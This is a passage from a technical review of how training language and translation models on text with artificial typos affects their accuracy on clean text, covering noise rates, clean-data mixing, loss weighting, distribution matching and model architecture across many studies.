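Clean BLEU falls by 0.24 points on average, and Karpukhin and colleagues treat the individual changes as fluctuations in both directions. In their test on Reddit posts, BLEU also moved both ways, falling from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and rising from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Since this recipe leaves practically no sentence without an edit, the clean words within edited sentences are apparently enough for a translation model to keep its clean BLEU.

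When the input contains typos, even a low typo rate is enough for noise training to make up for a small loss in clean accuracy. With 2.4% of the German test words misspelled, the noise-trained model led by 0.22 points. A straight line between that result and the one on clean text suggests that the two models would score equally with about 1.8% of words misspelled. The same calculation gives 2.3% for Czech. For French, the noise-trained model was ahead even on clean text.

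Belinkov and Bisk's natural errors altered 37% to 46% of the training words and lowered scores on clean text by 10.2 points on average. Karpukhin and colleagues' random edits altered 40% of the words and lowered scores by only 0.24 points. Because the rates are so close, something else must explain the gap. The random edits leave any longer word correctly spelled in 60% of its occurrences, whereas the natural errors leave a given word correctly spelled in either all of its occurrences or none.

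Karpukhin and colleagues also replaced the recurrent layers with a six-layer transformer, though they kept a character CNN as its input stage. They used deletions and insertions, which are absent from the artificial noise of Belinkov and Bisk. Drawing new edits in every epoch matters most for rare words. If a word occurs once in the training data and has a 40% chance of being edited, a model trained on a fixed noisy copy has a 40% chance of never seeing it spelled correctly. With new edits in each epoch, the chance of seeing the correct spelling at least once in five epochs is $1-0.4^5$, or 99%. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

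Karpukhin and colleagues tested the four edits separately but scored the results only on text with natural errors, so their results don't show how each edit affects accuracy on clean text. They give figures for German and report the same trend for French and Czech. Training with deletions alone, at 10% of words, raised BLEU on the misspelled German text by 4.90 points. Insertions raised it by 2.51 and swaps by 1.55, while substitutions lowered it by 0.50. Dropping deletions from the full mixture lowered BLEU by 8.38 points, compared with 4.53 for insertions, 3.11 for substitutions and 0.27 for swaps. Substitutions therefore helped only in combination with the other edits.

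### Changing the rate within one study

To isolate the effect of the amount of noise, researchers have to vary the rate and keep the model, data and kinds of edit the same. In the clearest example, *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French*, Chaoui and Khoury (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models to translate Coptic, the last stage of the Egyptian language, into French. To imitate damaged manuscripts, they corrupted verses by giving each character a 2% chance of being lost, a 2% chance of trading places with its neighbour and a 10% chance of being replaced by a similar-looking letter. They then made training sets in which 0%, 10%, 30%, 50% or 100% of the verses were corrupted.

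A verse has several good French translations, so the paper reports COMET and METEOR scores, which tolerate differences in wording. COMET is a trained model that predicts human ratings of a translation, and METEOR matches words while allowing for synonyms and shared stems. Both run from 0 to 1. The table gives the scores on clean test verses. The "Helsinki" model had already been trained on Coptic and French among many other languages, and the "Hiero" model on hieroglyphic texts.

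| Training verses with noise | Helsinki, COMET | Helsinki, METEOR | Hiero, COMET | Hiero, METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.731 | 0.563 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| 10% | 0.733 | 0.564 | 0.679 | 0.496 |
| 30% | 0.727 | 0.560 | 0.679 | 0.494 |
| 50% | 0.723 | 0.559 | 0.674 | 0.492 |
| 100% | 0.719 | 0.546 | 0.668 | 0.482 |

The loss grows slowly and almost steadily as the share of training verses with noise rises. At 100%, the models had lost 0.012 and 0.014 in COMET, about 2% of the original score, and 0.017 and 0.018 in METEOR, between 3% and 4%. METEOR fell more between 50% and 100% than between 0% and 50%, but COMET did not show this pattern. At 10%, the Helsinki model scored slightly better than without noise and the Hiero model slightly worse, but a second training run could easily reverse these differences.

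As the share of noisy training verses rises, most of the gain in robustness comes well before most of the loss in clean accuracy. On test verses that were all corrupted, noise in 10% of the training verses raised Helsinki's COMET from 0.579 to 0.665, and noise in all of them raised it to only 0.688. The lowest noise level thus gave 79% of the full gain for Helsinki and 74% for Hiero. Chaoui and Khoury recommend 50% as a general compromise, but their results suggest that something nearer 10% is better for a collection in which most texts are clean.

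The cost may have risen only gradually with the noise rate because a higher rate corrupted more verses without increasing the damage within each one. Even in a corrupted verse, at least 40% of six-letter words should stay intact. In the English–French experiment from *Visual Cues and Error Correction for Translation Robustness*, where all the training data were noisy, heavier noise raised the cost from 1.5 BLEU points to 19.8. Severe damage within training sentences seems to hurt translation of clean text far more than a larger number of mildly damaged sentences does, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

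Training on heavily corrupted text did little harm to clean accuracy in one grammatical task. Heigold and colleagues trained a model to label each word of a German newspaper corpus with its part of speech and grammatical form, choosing among 681 combinations. They replaced 0%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the training characters at random. At 30%, only about one six-letter word in eight stays intact, yet they report almost no loss on clean text at any of these rates. They published only a chart of the results, without the underlying numbers, so the loss could be a tenth of a point or a full point. Grammatical labelling may also tolerate noise better than translation does, because word endings and neighbouring words reveal a noun's case even when its stem is unreadable.

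They trained their translation models on only one mixture of noise. It left 50% of the training sentences clean, applied swaps to 20% with a probability of 5% per position, replaced 5% of the characters at random in another 20%, and scrambled the words in the remaining 10%. Clean BLEU for a German–English model that reads characters fell from 30.7 to 30.6, while a model with a subword tokenizer fell from 31.6 to 30.4. The subword model thus lost its advantage over the character model on clean text. Its loss of 1.2 points is large for this amount of noise. By the formula for independent edits, the mixture left about 80% of six-letter words intact, more than the recipe of Karpukhin and colleagues did.

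In experiments on finding names in English news, Namysl and colleagues jointly varied the share of characters corrupted in the noisy copy and the weight $\alpha$ of that copy in the loss. Most settings matched or beat normal training on clean text, and accuracy was best at 10% to 30% noise. Clean accuracy fell only at $\alpha=5$, which puts 83% of the weight on corrupted text. Noise levels that are harmless at equal weight can therefore lower clean accuracy when the clean copy has little weight. *Empirical Error Modeling Improves Robustness of Noisy Neural Sequence Labeling* (2021) continued this work with error generators trained on the mistakes of text-recognition software. These generators altered 18% to 19.5% of the training words. The paper suggests that this share shifted the balance toward accuracy on noisy text and away from clean text. This explanation for why the methods differed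 is a conjecture, since the paper did not deliberately vary the share.

### Word-level and mixed noise

Two more sweeps use edits that go beyond single letters, and in both, heavier noise lowered clean BLEU. In *Toward Robust Neural Machine Translation for Noisy Input Sequences*, Sperber, Niehues and Waibel (2017) trained a Spanish–English model on correct transcripts of telephone calls. To help it cope with speech recognition errors, they then fine-tuned it on transcripts with whole words randomly deleted, inserted or substituted. Their noise parameter, which ran from 0.01 to 0.4, was roughly the average share of words edited in a sentence.

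On correct transcripts, one configuration with noise beat the baseline, and scores fell quickly as the noise parameter grew. The study's conference poster has the summary "Noise mostly does not help". The chart of clean scores runs from 53 to 56 BLEU, so the largest loss was probably under three points. Even on speech recognizer output with 41% of its words wrong, the best training noise was far below 41%, and results at 0.4 were poor.

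These numbers don't transfer directly to typos. Replacing "boat" with a random word from a vocabulary of 14,648 removes the information entirely, whereas "baot" still identifies the word. But Sperber and colleagues describe a danger that applies to any noisy source text. A translation model predicts each English word partly from the source sentence and partly from the English words it has already written. If the source is unreliable during training, the model may learn to rely too much on its own output and too little on the source, even when the source is clean. This would also lower clean accuracy, but only in models that generate text, and Sperber and colleagues didn't measure it.

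They also fine-tuned on real speech-recognition output, but this gave worse translations of noisy speech than fine-tuning on their artificial noise. One possible reason they gave is that the model overfitted to the errors, which were the same in every epoch. Belinkov and Bisk's fixed noisy copies have the same weakness.

Vaibhav, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness of Machine Translation with Synthetic Noise*, tried to imitate the style of social media in French–English translation. In 100,000 sentences from the European Parliament, they gave each word a 4% chance of a spelling error, a 1.5% chance of a grammatical error, a 0.7% chance of an added expletive and a 0.2% chance of an emoticon. They then varied the amount of noise and measured BLEU on a clean set of news discussions. The relationship between noise and BLEU looked linear, and expletives lowered BLEU the most.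 Because they also added expletives and emoticons to the English side, the model learned to write them, which is a different problem from misreading typos.

On unedited Reddit posts, fine-tuning on sentences with artificial noise lowered BLEU from 14.42 to 13.53. After both models were fine-tuned further on 20,000 real Reddit sentences, the one trained on artificial noise first scored 25.05 and the other scored 23.74. Later training on real text can therefore reverse a loss that noise training causes on unedited text.

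### Fine-tuned language models

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from tests of a single amount of noise. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models with and without character noise in part of the training inputs, but they don't state how large that part was. They updated all the parameters of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they trained only an add-on about 0.5% of the model's size.

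| Model | Task | Clean accuracy, normal | Clean accuracy, noise | Cost in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | News topics | 67% | 68% | −1 |
| 1.5 billion | Film-review sentiment | 90% | 87% | 3 |
| 7 billion | News topics | 76% | 72% | 4 |
| 7 billion | Film-review sentiment | 91% | 91% | 0 |

Clean accuracy fell by 3 and 4 points in two of the four rows, although Tao and colleagues describe it as essentially unchanged, within a point of the baseline. The other two rows fit that description. The 3- and 4-point losses are larger than any in the Karpukhin recipe, though accuracy and BLEU are different scales. A couple of points may be chance, since the normally trained larger model scored 76%, 78%, 76% and 78% on news topics as the test noise rose from 0% to 15% of characters.

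For sentiment classification with the small model, noise training lowered accuracy on clean text and at every test rate up to 20% of characters. It helped only at 30%, where the score rose from 57% to 62%. With the larger model, noise training on the same task did not lower clean accuracy and raised the score at 30% by 19 points. The effects on clean and noisy text can therefore both depend on the model, even for the same task. The loss of clean accuracy also depends on the learning rate. When Tao and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of already trained models on pairs of clean and noisy text, a rate of $10^{-5}$ reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks to nearly zero, whereas a rate ten times lower preserved clean accuracy.

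In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, adding random noise to half of the training items did not measurably reduce accuracy on clean text. In Portuguese, it still recovered about half of the accuracy lost to test noise at a rate of 10%, raising the score from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text.

### Correct spellings left in the training text

The studies measure noise per character, word, sentence or verse, so their rates can't be compared directly. The share of training words that remain correctly spelled is a rough common measure. The shares for Heigold and colleagues and for Chaoui and Khoury assume six-letter words and independent edits.

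| Training text | Words left correct | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|
| Heigold and colleagues, translation | about 80% | 0.1 BLEU with characters, 1.2 with subwords |
| Karpukhin and colleagues | 60% | −0.3 to 0.7 BLEU |
| Chaoui and Khoury, all verses noisy | at least 40% | 0.012 to 0.014 COMET |
| Belinkov and Bisk, keyboard typos | practically none | 1.9 to 4.1 BLEU |
| Belinkov and Bisk, natural errors | 54% to 63%, always the same words | 8.0 to 13.8 BLEU |

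For random edits, the loss in clean accuracy stays near zero, or within about one BLEU point, as long as most words are spelled correctly in a good share of their occurrences. It reaches a few points when no correct spellings remain. Natural errors don't follow this pattern because some words never appear correctly spelled, which the average share of correct words doesn't show. A better measure of the amount of noise would be how often each word appears correctly spelled in training, but none of these studies reports that.

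Data are scarcest at the noise levels where the clean-accuracy cost would be expected to rise quickly. No translation study in the table has a point between the 40% in the Coptic verse experiment and the keyboard-typo experiment, which left almost no words correct. The tagging experiment of Heigold and colleagues covers this range, with about 12% of six-letter words intact at its highest rate, but its results appear only as a chart, and tagging may be unusually tolerant of noise. At the light noise levels practitioners would want to use, the costs are so small that repeated training runs are needed to tell them from zero, and none of the translation studies here reports clean scores averaged over several runs. For large language models, a sweep of character-noise rates with a clean score at every step would be more informative than another test at a single rate.

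## Mixing in clean text, noise schedules and matching the original model

A translation model trained without any correctly spelled words can lose several BLEU points on clean text. The obvious remedy is to keep some clean text in the training data, which can also prevent a pretrained model from overwriting what it learned earlier. Other methods with the same aim give clean text more weight in the loss, introduce the noise late in training, or penalize predictions that drift from the original model's.

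### Clean copies beside the noisy ones

Srivastava and Chiang (2023), in *Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects*, trained on clean text mixed with very noisy copies of it. They wanted BERT models to handle dialects absent from the training data, whose spellings differ from the standard language much as typos do. They edited one letter in 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the words. One recipe added a single noisy copy to the original training set, so half of the examples were clean. The other added four noisy copies, one each for insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps, so a fifth were clean.

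Each setting had five training runs. The table gives average accuracy on the standard language, which is the clean accuracy here.

| Task | No noise | Half clean, every word edited in the rest | One fifth clean, 25% of words edited in the rest | One fifth clean, every word edited in the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, intent of a request | 98.2 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 99.0 |
| Italian, intent of a request | 97.5 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 96.6 |
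| Romanian, news topic | 77.7 | 77.9 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| Spanish, sentiment of tweets | 66.9 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 67.2 |

In Srivastava and Chiang's experiments, putting a typo in every word of the noisy copies barely changed the average over the four tasks, which was 85.1 without noise, 85.1 with half of the text clean and 85.0 with a fifth clean. The half-clean recipe also raised accuracy on two German dialects by about 20 and 31 points. Training with keyboard typos in every word lowered the scores of Belinkov and Bisk's translation models by 1.9 to 4.1 BLEU points, but those models started from random values and had no clean copies. Srivastava and Chiang always kept a clean copy and started from a pretrained model, so either difference could explain why their average barely fell.

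The one clear drop, 2.6 points on Romanian news, occurred at the lowest noise level, with 25% of words edited. As that share rose to 100%, the drop shrank to 1.4, 0.7 and 0.4 points, though one would expect it to grow if typos were the cause. Repetition is a more likely cause. On this task the half-clean model was trained on each article four times, and the other model was trained on it ten times, in five slightly different versions. At 25% noise these versions are nearly identical, which encourages the model to memorize them. Srivastava and Chiang had already found that the half-clean recipe did worse on Romanian validation data after five epochs, also ten passes, than after two. Part of a measured drop in clean accuracy can therefore come from the extra copies rather than from the misspellings in them.

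Their work built on Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages by Injecting Character-level Noise*, who also added noise during continued pretraining, when a finished model goes on learning to fill in masked words on new text before it learns a specific task. Aepli and Sennrich edited one character in 15% of the words. For a German BERT model that labeled the parts of speech in Swiss German, noise in the task data raised accuracy from 50.7% to 72.8%. Noise in the continued pretraining made little difference. With noisy task data, accuracy was 71.1% after continued pretraining on clean German news and 70.5% after continued pretraining on noisy news. They write that the gains came without "substantial performance losses" in the source languages, but their tables contain only scores on the related languages.

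Continued pretraining did more for typos in *BERTwich* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2023). They inserted new layers below and above BERT's own, continued pretraining on Wikipedia text with 5% of the letters edited, and then fine-tuned on one clean and one noisy copy of the task data. BERT splits the typo "studebt" into "stud", "eb" and "t". They argue that with the new layers, the model can learn to map these pieces to its existing representation of "student", instead of overwriting what it learned about each piece until together they mean "student".

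On film reviews with one keyboard typo in every word, ordinary BERT scored 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Adding noise to 30% of the letters in the second copy raised this to 66.1%, and continued pretraining on noisy text raised it to 73.8%. The fresh layers helped less, bringing the best score to 74.7%. Because the continued pretraining also updated BERT's original layers, the method doesn't force the old representations to stay as they were. The method could plausibly protect clean accuracy, but scores on misspelled reviews can't show whether it does.

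### Weighting the clean and the noisy loss

One can also keep a single noisy copy and change its weight instead of changing the number of copies. Namysl and colleagues multiply the loss on the noisy copy by a weight $\alpha$, so four noisy copies beside one clean copy correspond to $\alpha=4$. They got the best results with $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 2, which puts a third to two thirds of the weight on noisy text.

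Their main experiments used $\alpha=1$ and edited 10% of the characters. They covered eight combinations of a dataset and a way of representing words, in English and German, and compared two objectives. The first trains on the correct labels for both copies. The second, stability training, uses the labels only for the clean copy and adds a penalty when the predictions on the two copies differ:

$$L(\theta,x,y)+\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)\big).$$

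The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. The scores are F1, which combines precision (the share of reported names that are correct) with recall (the share of true names that the model finds).

| Objective | Clean F1, average change | Clean F1, range of changes | F1 on text with recognition errors, average change |
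|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for both copies | +0.20 | −0.31 to +0.57 | +10.3 |
| Stability penalty | −0.15 | −0.62 to +0.20 | +9.5 |

Both objectives barely lower clean F1, and using the labels for both copies is slightly better on both measures. The differences in clean F1 are small, and another training run might reverse some of them. Still, the stability penalty could plausibly lower clean scores. Suppose that in a two-label task the model gives the right label a probability of 0.99 on the clean sentence and 0.60 on the noisy one. The clean loss is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.46. If the clean probability falls to 0.90 and the noisy one doesn't change, the clean loss rises to 0.11 but the penalty falls to 0.23, so the total drops from 0.47 to 0.33. Training can therefore reduce the total loss by weakening a correct prediction on clean text. When the noisy copy has its own label loss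 instead of the penalty, lowering the clean probability doesn't reduce the total.

Namysl and colleagues also froze the pretrained word vectors and trained only the layers above them and some small character-level vectors, so noise training could not overwrite what the pretrained networks had learned. This may partly explain the small loss in clean accuracy, and the result might not carry over to full fine-tuning.

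### Fine-tuning on the examples a finished model handles worst

In *Robust Learning for Text Classification with Multi-source Noise Simulation*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2021) first fine-tuned Chinese BERT on clean sentences, kept the version with the best validation loss, and then trained it on a mixture of clean and noisy sentences. The tasks were to detect metaphor, personification and parallelism in essays by primary-school pupils. The noise imitated the errors of handwriting-recognition software. These errors replace or drop whole characters and sometimes whole phrases, so a Chinese sentence loses more per error than an English word with one wrong letter.

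They generated far more noisy sentences than they could use efficiently and used the model to select among them. Before each epoch, the procedure computes the model's internal representations of every clean sentence and its noisy versions, ranks the clean-noisy pairs by the distance between their representations, and keeps the most distant pairs, called hard examples. The model then trains on these and all the clean sentences, with a stability penalty on the distance. This method, hard-example mining, lies between random-noise and adversarial training because part of the noise is drawn at random, but the current model determines which noisy sentences enter the loss.

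The table gives F1 on clean test sentences, on a scale of 100.

| Training | Metaphor | Personification | Parallelism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean text only | 86.4 | 84.1 | 73.5 |
| Then clean text plus random edits | 87.9 | 83.7 | 75.3 |
| Then clean text plus simulated recognition errors | 87.5 | 84.3 | 75.3 |
| The same, with hard examples and the stability penalty | 88.7 | 85.7 | 76.6 |

The full method has the best clean score in every column, 1.6 to 3.1 points above clean training and 1.2 to 1.4 points above training on the same simulated errors without selection or penalty. On real output from the less accurate of two recognition programs, it scored 3.3 to 9.4 points higher than clean training.

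The gains on clean text depend on few sentences, however. Only 64 of the 2,059 sentences in the personification test contain a personification. Precision and recall imply that the clean-trained model found 53 of them and raised 9 false alarms, while the full method found 51 and raised 4. The F1 gain of 1.6 points therefore comes from five fewer false alarms, minus the effect of two more misses. Three of the comparison methods lost 0.3 to 0.4 points of clean F1 on personification, although Xu and colleagues write that every robust training method improved clean F1 in all three tasks. When they used each kind of simulated error separately, with BERT and with RoBERTa, clean F1 fell in 6 of 18 cases, by as much as 2.1 points.

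The low learning rate may have protected the finished model as much as the choice of examples did. Xu and colleagues used rates of $5\cdot10^{-8}$ and $5\cdot10^{-7}$, at least 20 times lower than the $10^{-5}$ that Srivastava and Chiang used for fine-tuning in *BERTwich*. At these rates the parameters barely move, which limits both the harm and the benefit of the noise. Xu and colleagues also did not continue training the clean-trained model at these rates on clean sentences alone, so some of the gain in clean F1 could come from the additional steps.

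### Matching the original model's predictions

All of these methods need labeled data for a task. Kojima and colleagues wanted to change a general-purpose language model, which learns by predicting the next piece of text, or token. Noise creates an additional problem for such a model because every token in its training text is first a target and then part of the input. A classifier reads a typo and predicts a label, but a language model trained on "the wahle swam" in the ordinary way learns to write "wahle".

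The method starts from the mixture already described, in which half of the documents stay clean and each of the others gets its own random severity, the probability that any given word is edited. One document may have typos in about a tenth of its words and another in almost all of them.

The method then removes the corrupted words from the targets but keeps them in the input, so the model reads them without being trained to predict them. On average, a noisy document keeps half of its words as targets and a clean document keeps all of them, so clean documents account for about two thirds of both the targets and the loss. In the notation of Namysl and colleagues, this corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 0.5, the lower end of the range that worked best for them.

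For the remaining targets, the method doesn't use the word that actually comes next. It uses the whole list of probabilities that the original model assigns to the next token after reading the clean text. Let $\theta^*$ be the original parameters, $c_j$ the clean text before the target $j$ and $\tilde c_j$ the noisy version of that text. The loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j}\sum_{v}P_{\theta^*}(v\mid c_j)\,\log P_\theta(v\mid \tilde c_j),$$

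where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $j$ over the $N$ uncorrupted tokens in the batch. This is distribution matching. In the example, the model reads "the wahle" and learns to predict what the original model predicts after "the whale".

On clean documents, $\tilde c_j$ equals $c_j$, and the loss penalizes departures from the original model's predictions. The inner sum, with its minus sign, equals the entropy of the original prediction plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and the new one. Only the divergence depends on $\theta$, and it is zero when the two predictions agree. Training starts at $\theta=\theta^*$, so the clean documents contribute no gradient in the first step, and the update comes entirely from the noisy ones. Once an update changes the predictions on clean text, the gradient from the clean documents pushes them back toward the original.

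In ordinary next-token prediction, the gradient on a single example is usually nonzero even when the model's probabilities are exactly right. If the model correctly gives three possible words the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the text continues with the second word, the gradient on the three scores is 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2, so the update changes a correct prediction. These changes cancel over many examples, but may not over a small batch. With distribution matching, the corresponding gradient is the difference between the new and the original probabilities, which is zero when the model still gives its original probabilities.

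Kojima and colleagues also froze the original weights and trained only small added matrices, a technique called LoRA, which they expected to reduce forgetting. Switching off these matrices restores the original model, so the method can compute $P_{\theta^*}$ without storing a second copy. They trained for 1,000 steps on about 64 million tokens of web text from the FineWeb collection, at a constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$.

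### Clean scores for five language models

The models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. Kojima and colleagues put four solved examples in the prompt and asked for the topic of a news item (AG News, four topics) or the sentiment of a film review (SST-2). They also measured perplexity on 1,000 FineWeb documents that the model had not trained on and 1,000 documents from another web collection, RedPajama. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Each cell gives the original score and, in brackets, the change after noise training.

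| Model | AG News, accuracy | SST-2, accuracy | FineWeb, perplexity | RedPajama, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | 66.4 (+0.8) | 62.4 (+2.1) | 25.60 (−0.01) | 26.97 (+0.86) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 71.1 (−0.5) | 93.0 (0.0) | 16.94 (−0.01) | 16.04 (+0.08) |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 72.2 (+0.8) | 88.1 (+1.9) | 18.51 (+0.02) | 10.68 (+0.15) |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 86.2 (+0.5) | 95.2 (−0.3) | 9.49 (+0.08) | 6.84 (+0.21) |
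| Llama 3, 8 billion | 83.3 (+0.5) | 94.6 (0.0) | 12.60 (+0.12) | 8.16 (+0.08) |

Clean accuracy changed by −0.5 to +2.1 points, with an average gain of 0.6. The tests contain 1,000 news items and 872 reviews, so the largest loss amounts to a net five more news items wrong. On text with a random edit in about half of the words, accuracy rose for every model, by 2.3 to 5.8 points on news and 1.9 to 4.6 on reviews.

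Perplexity worsened in eight of the ten cases, including all five models on RedPajama, with rises of about 3% for GPT2-XL and Mistral. Kojima and colleagues describe it as almost the same before and after, and the rises are small. But perplexity is more sensitive than accuracy to a slight loss, because it reflects small shifts in every prediction, while accuracy changes only when the top answer does. The rises were mostly larger on RedPajama than on FineWeb, the source of the training text, which suggests that the models forgot a little and that training on FineWeb partly hid it.

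Four of the five models also lost between 0.3 and 1.0 points on summaries of clean news articles, from starting values of 19.3 to 28.5. These scores are ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary and is also out of 100, and the test had only 200 articles. On six other English tasks, including school science questions and everyday reasoning, the 30 changes ranged from −0.8 to +1.1 and averaged almost zero. The 40 changes on sentence-pair tasks in English, German, French and Spanish also averaged almost zero but varied more, from −2.1 to +1.8.

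### Which part of the method matters

To find out what each step contributes, Kojima and colleagues trained Llama 3 and GPT2-XL with parts of the method missing and all other settings the same. The table shows accuracy on clean AG News.

| Further training | Llama 3, 8 billion | GPT2-XL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 66.4 |
| Ordinary prediction on clean text | 68.9 | 54.1 |
| Ordinary prediction on noisy text | 4.3 | 52.5 |
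| Noisy text, corrupted words not targets | 63.3 | 55.6 |
| The same, matching the original model's probabilities | 83.8 | 67.2 |

Llama 3's accuracy of 4.3% is far below the 25% expected from guessing among four equally frequent topics, so the model probably failed to produce a valid topic name most of the time. Removing the corrupted words from the targets restored 59 points, which fits the worry that the model learns to write typos. GPT2-XL trained on the same kind of text and lost only 1.6 points more than it did with clean text, so this danger varies a lot between models.

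Ordinary training on clean text also lowered Llama 3 by 14.4 points and GPT2-XL by 12.3, so noise does not explain the whole collapse. Kojima and colleagues suspect that small batches made the training unstable. The constant learning rate of $10^{-4}$ could also have contributed, but they did not vary either factor. When they split clean words into pieces at random, a technique called BPE-dropout, Llama 3 dropped to 1.1%, lower than with typos.

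The measured loss in clean accuracy therefore depends on the baseline. Training Llama 3 on noisy text, with corrupted words removed from the targets, lowered its clean accuracy by 20.0 points compared with the untouched model, but by 5.6 compared with the same model after 1,000 steps on clean text. The second figure is the better estimate of the effect of the noise. For GPT2-XL, the same comparisons show a loss of 10.8 points and a gain of 1.5. The full method gains 13 to 15 points over the models trained on clean text, but these gains only reflect how much accuracy the ordinary training lost. For distribution matching, the untouched model is the fairer baseline, and the changes from it are +0.5 and +0.8 points.

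Matching the original probabilities evidently stabilizes training, and that accounts for most of its advantage here. It is unclear how much of the protection comes from the clean half of the documents, since no run used distribution matching on noisy documents alone. No run replaced LoRA with full training either. Anyone who wanted to drop one of these safeguards to save computation would have to test the effect first.

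### Raising the noise gradually

A training schedule could also start with clean text and gradually add typos, similar to curriculum learning, in which a model is trained on easy examples before hard ones. None of the studies here compares a rising rate of character noise with a constant one, or clean-first training with a mixture from the start, and such tests seem to be rare.

Curricula are familiar in machine translation, but "noise" there usually doesn't mean typos. *Reinforced Curriculum Learning on Pre-trained Neural Machine Translation Models* (2020) includes a baseline curriculum that moves from noisier to cleaner data, where the noise is poor training examples detected using a small trusted dataset. The baseline's results are therefore weak evidence about typos, and its order is the reverse of a rising noise schedule.

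Indirect evidence suggests that a slow start is unnecessary when something else protects the clean predictions. Kojima and colleagues mixed all severities from the first step and tested on AG News every 250 steps. Clean accuracy stayed almost the same throughout, while accuracy on noisy text rose steeply at first and then more slowly. Karpukhin and colleagues left 60% of words clean throughout training and also lost almost no clean BLEU.

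*BERTwich* uses the closest thing to a rising noise schedule, because it pretrains with 5% of letters edited and then fine-tunes with up to 40%. With 30% noise in fine-tuning, BERT scored 86.6% on Swiss German with the first stage and 90.1% without it. At the same setting, the first stage raised the score on the film reviews with typos by 7.7 points. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the schedule, because the first stage also added a large amount of training on Wikipedia.

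The effect of a noise schedule probably depends on why training on noise lowers clean accuracy. If the cause is too few correct spellings in the training data, the total amount of clean text should matter more than when it appears, and gradually raising the noise level would gain little over a constant mixture with the same average. If later training overwrites earlier learning, the last stage matters most, so ending with heavy noise would be worst for clean accuracy. Ending with clean text would be best, though it might undo some of the robustness.

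A direct test would take little compute. The same model could be trained three times, once with 20% of the words edited throughout, once with the rate rising from 0% to 40%, and once with it falling from 40% to 0%, so that all three runs contain the same number of typos. A fourth run on clean text for the same number of steps would provide the baseline. Because the differences in this section are so small, each run would need to be repeated several times.

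## Model size, architecture and pretraining

The choice of model may matter as much for clean accuracy as changes to the data or training, such as clean copies, low learning rates and distribution matching. If clean accuracy falls because the model has limited capacity, a more expressive model should lose less. Belinkov and Bisk trained two translation models of very different ability on the same noisy text, and their results at first seem to support this prediction.

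### A model that averages letters

The weaker model represents each source word by the average of its letter vectors, then passes these averages through recurrent layers like those of the character CNN. An average ignores letter order, so a scrambled word gets the same vector as the original, and "trial" gets the same vector as "trail". Without noise in training, this model scores 34.26 BLEU on clean French, about eight points below the character CNN's 42.54.

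Training on a mixture of scrambled words, keyboard typos and natural errors lowered the character CNN's clean BLEU in French by 5.6 points, to 36.97. The averaging model lost 31.2 points and fell to 3.10, so it hardly translated at all.

Limited capacity is a doubtful explanation for this collapse, because the averaging model processes a scrambled word exactly as it does the original. For this model, the mixture of scrambling, keyboard typos and natural errors was therefore one-third clean text, and should have been easier than a mixture of only typos and natural errors. The table gives the averaging model's clean BLEU for every recipe.

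| Noise in the training text | Sentences that look clean to this model | French | German | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | all | 34.26 | 27.53 | 3.73 |
| Keyboard typos | none | 31.88 | 10.04 | 2.03 |
| Keyboard typos, or scrambling | half | 13.60 | 26.59 | 9.97 |
| Natural errors | very few | 26.94 | 15.65 | 1.66 |
| Natural errors, or scrambling | half | 28.28 | 13.87 | 4.89 |
| Keyboard typos, or natural errors | very few | 31.30 | 6.62 | 1.62 |
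| All three | a third | 3.10 | 8.02 | 1.73 |

In German, training on keyboard typos lowered clean BLEU from 27.53 to 10.04, and adding scrambled sentences brought it back to 26.59. In French, adding scrambled sentences lowered the score from 31.88 to 13.60. A need for some clean text would explain the German recovery but not the French drop. Across the three languages, adding scrambled sentences raised clean BLEU in six of nine comparisons and lowered it in three, once by 28 points. The Czech model scored 3.73 when trained without noise and 9.97 when half of its training sentences had a keyboard typo in every word. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that the complex word forms of Czech explain its low scores, but word forms can't explain why training on typos more than doubled the score.

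Unstable training fits these jumps better than a lack of capacity does, although one score per recipe can't confirm it. In the French runs that seem to have gone well, the weaker model, which ignores letter order and so had less accuracy to lose, lost less than the stronger character CNN. Training on keyboard typos lowered the weaker model's clean BLEU by 2.4 points, against 4.1 for the character CNN, and training on natural errors lowered it by 7.3 points, against 13.8.

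### What the filters learned

The character CNN handled all three kinds of noise at once, although its filters are sensitive to letter order. Belinkov and Bisk guessed that different filters specialize in different kinds of noise. Each filter has a separate set of weights for each of its six letter positions. If these sets are equal, the filter adds up the six letters regardless of order, much as the averaging model does.

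To test the guess, they measured how much each filter's weights vary across its six letter positions. Each letter vector has 25 numbers, so each filter has 25 groups of six weights. They computed the variance within each group and averaged it over the 1,000 filters, which gave 25 averages per model. These averages were close to zero in the model trained on scrambled words, whose filters had become nearly insensitive to letter order. They were much larger in the models trained on keyboard typos or natural errors, where a letter's position still carries information. The model trained on all three kinds of noise fell in between.

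An intermediate average would result if the filters were specialized, with some ignoring order and others not, or if every filter were moderately sensitive to order. The comparison also lacks a model trained on clean text, so it doesn't show how much noise training changed the filters.

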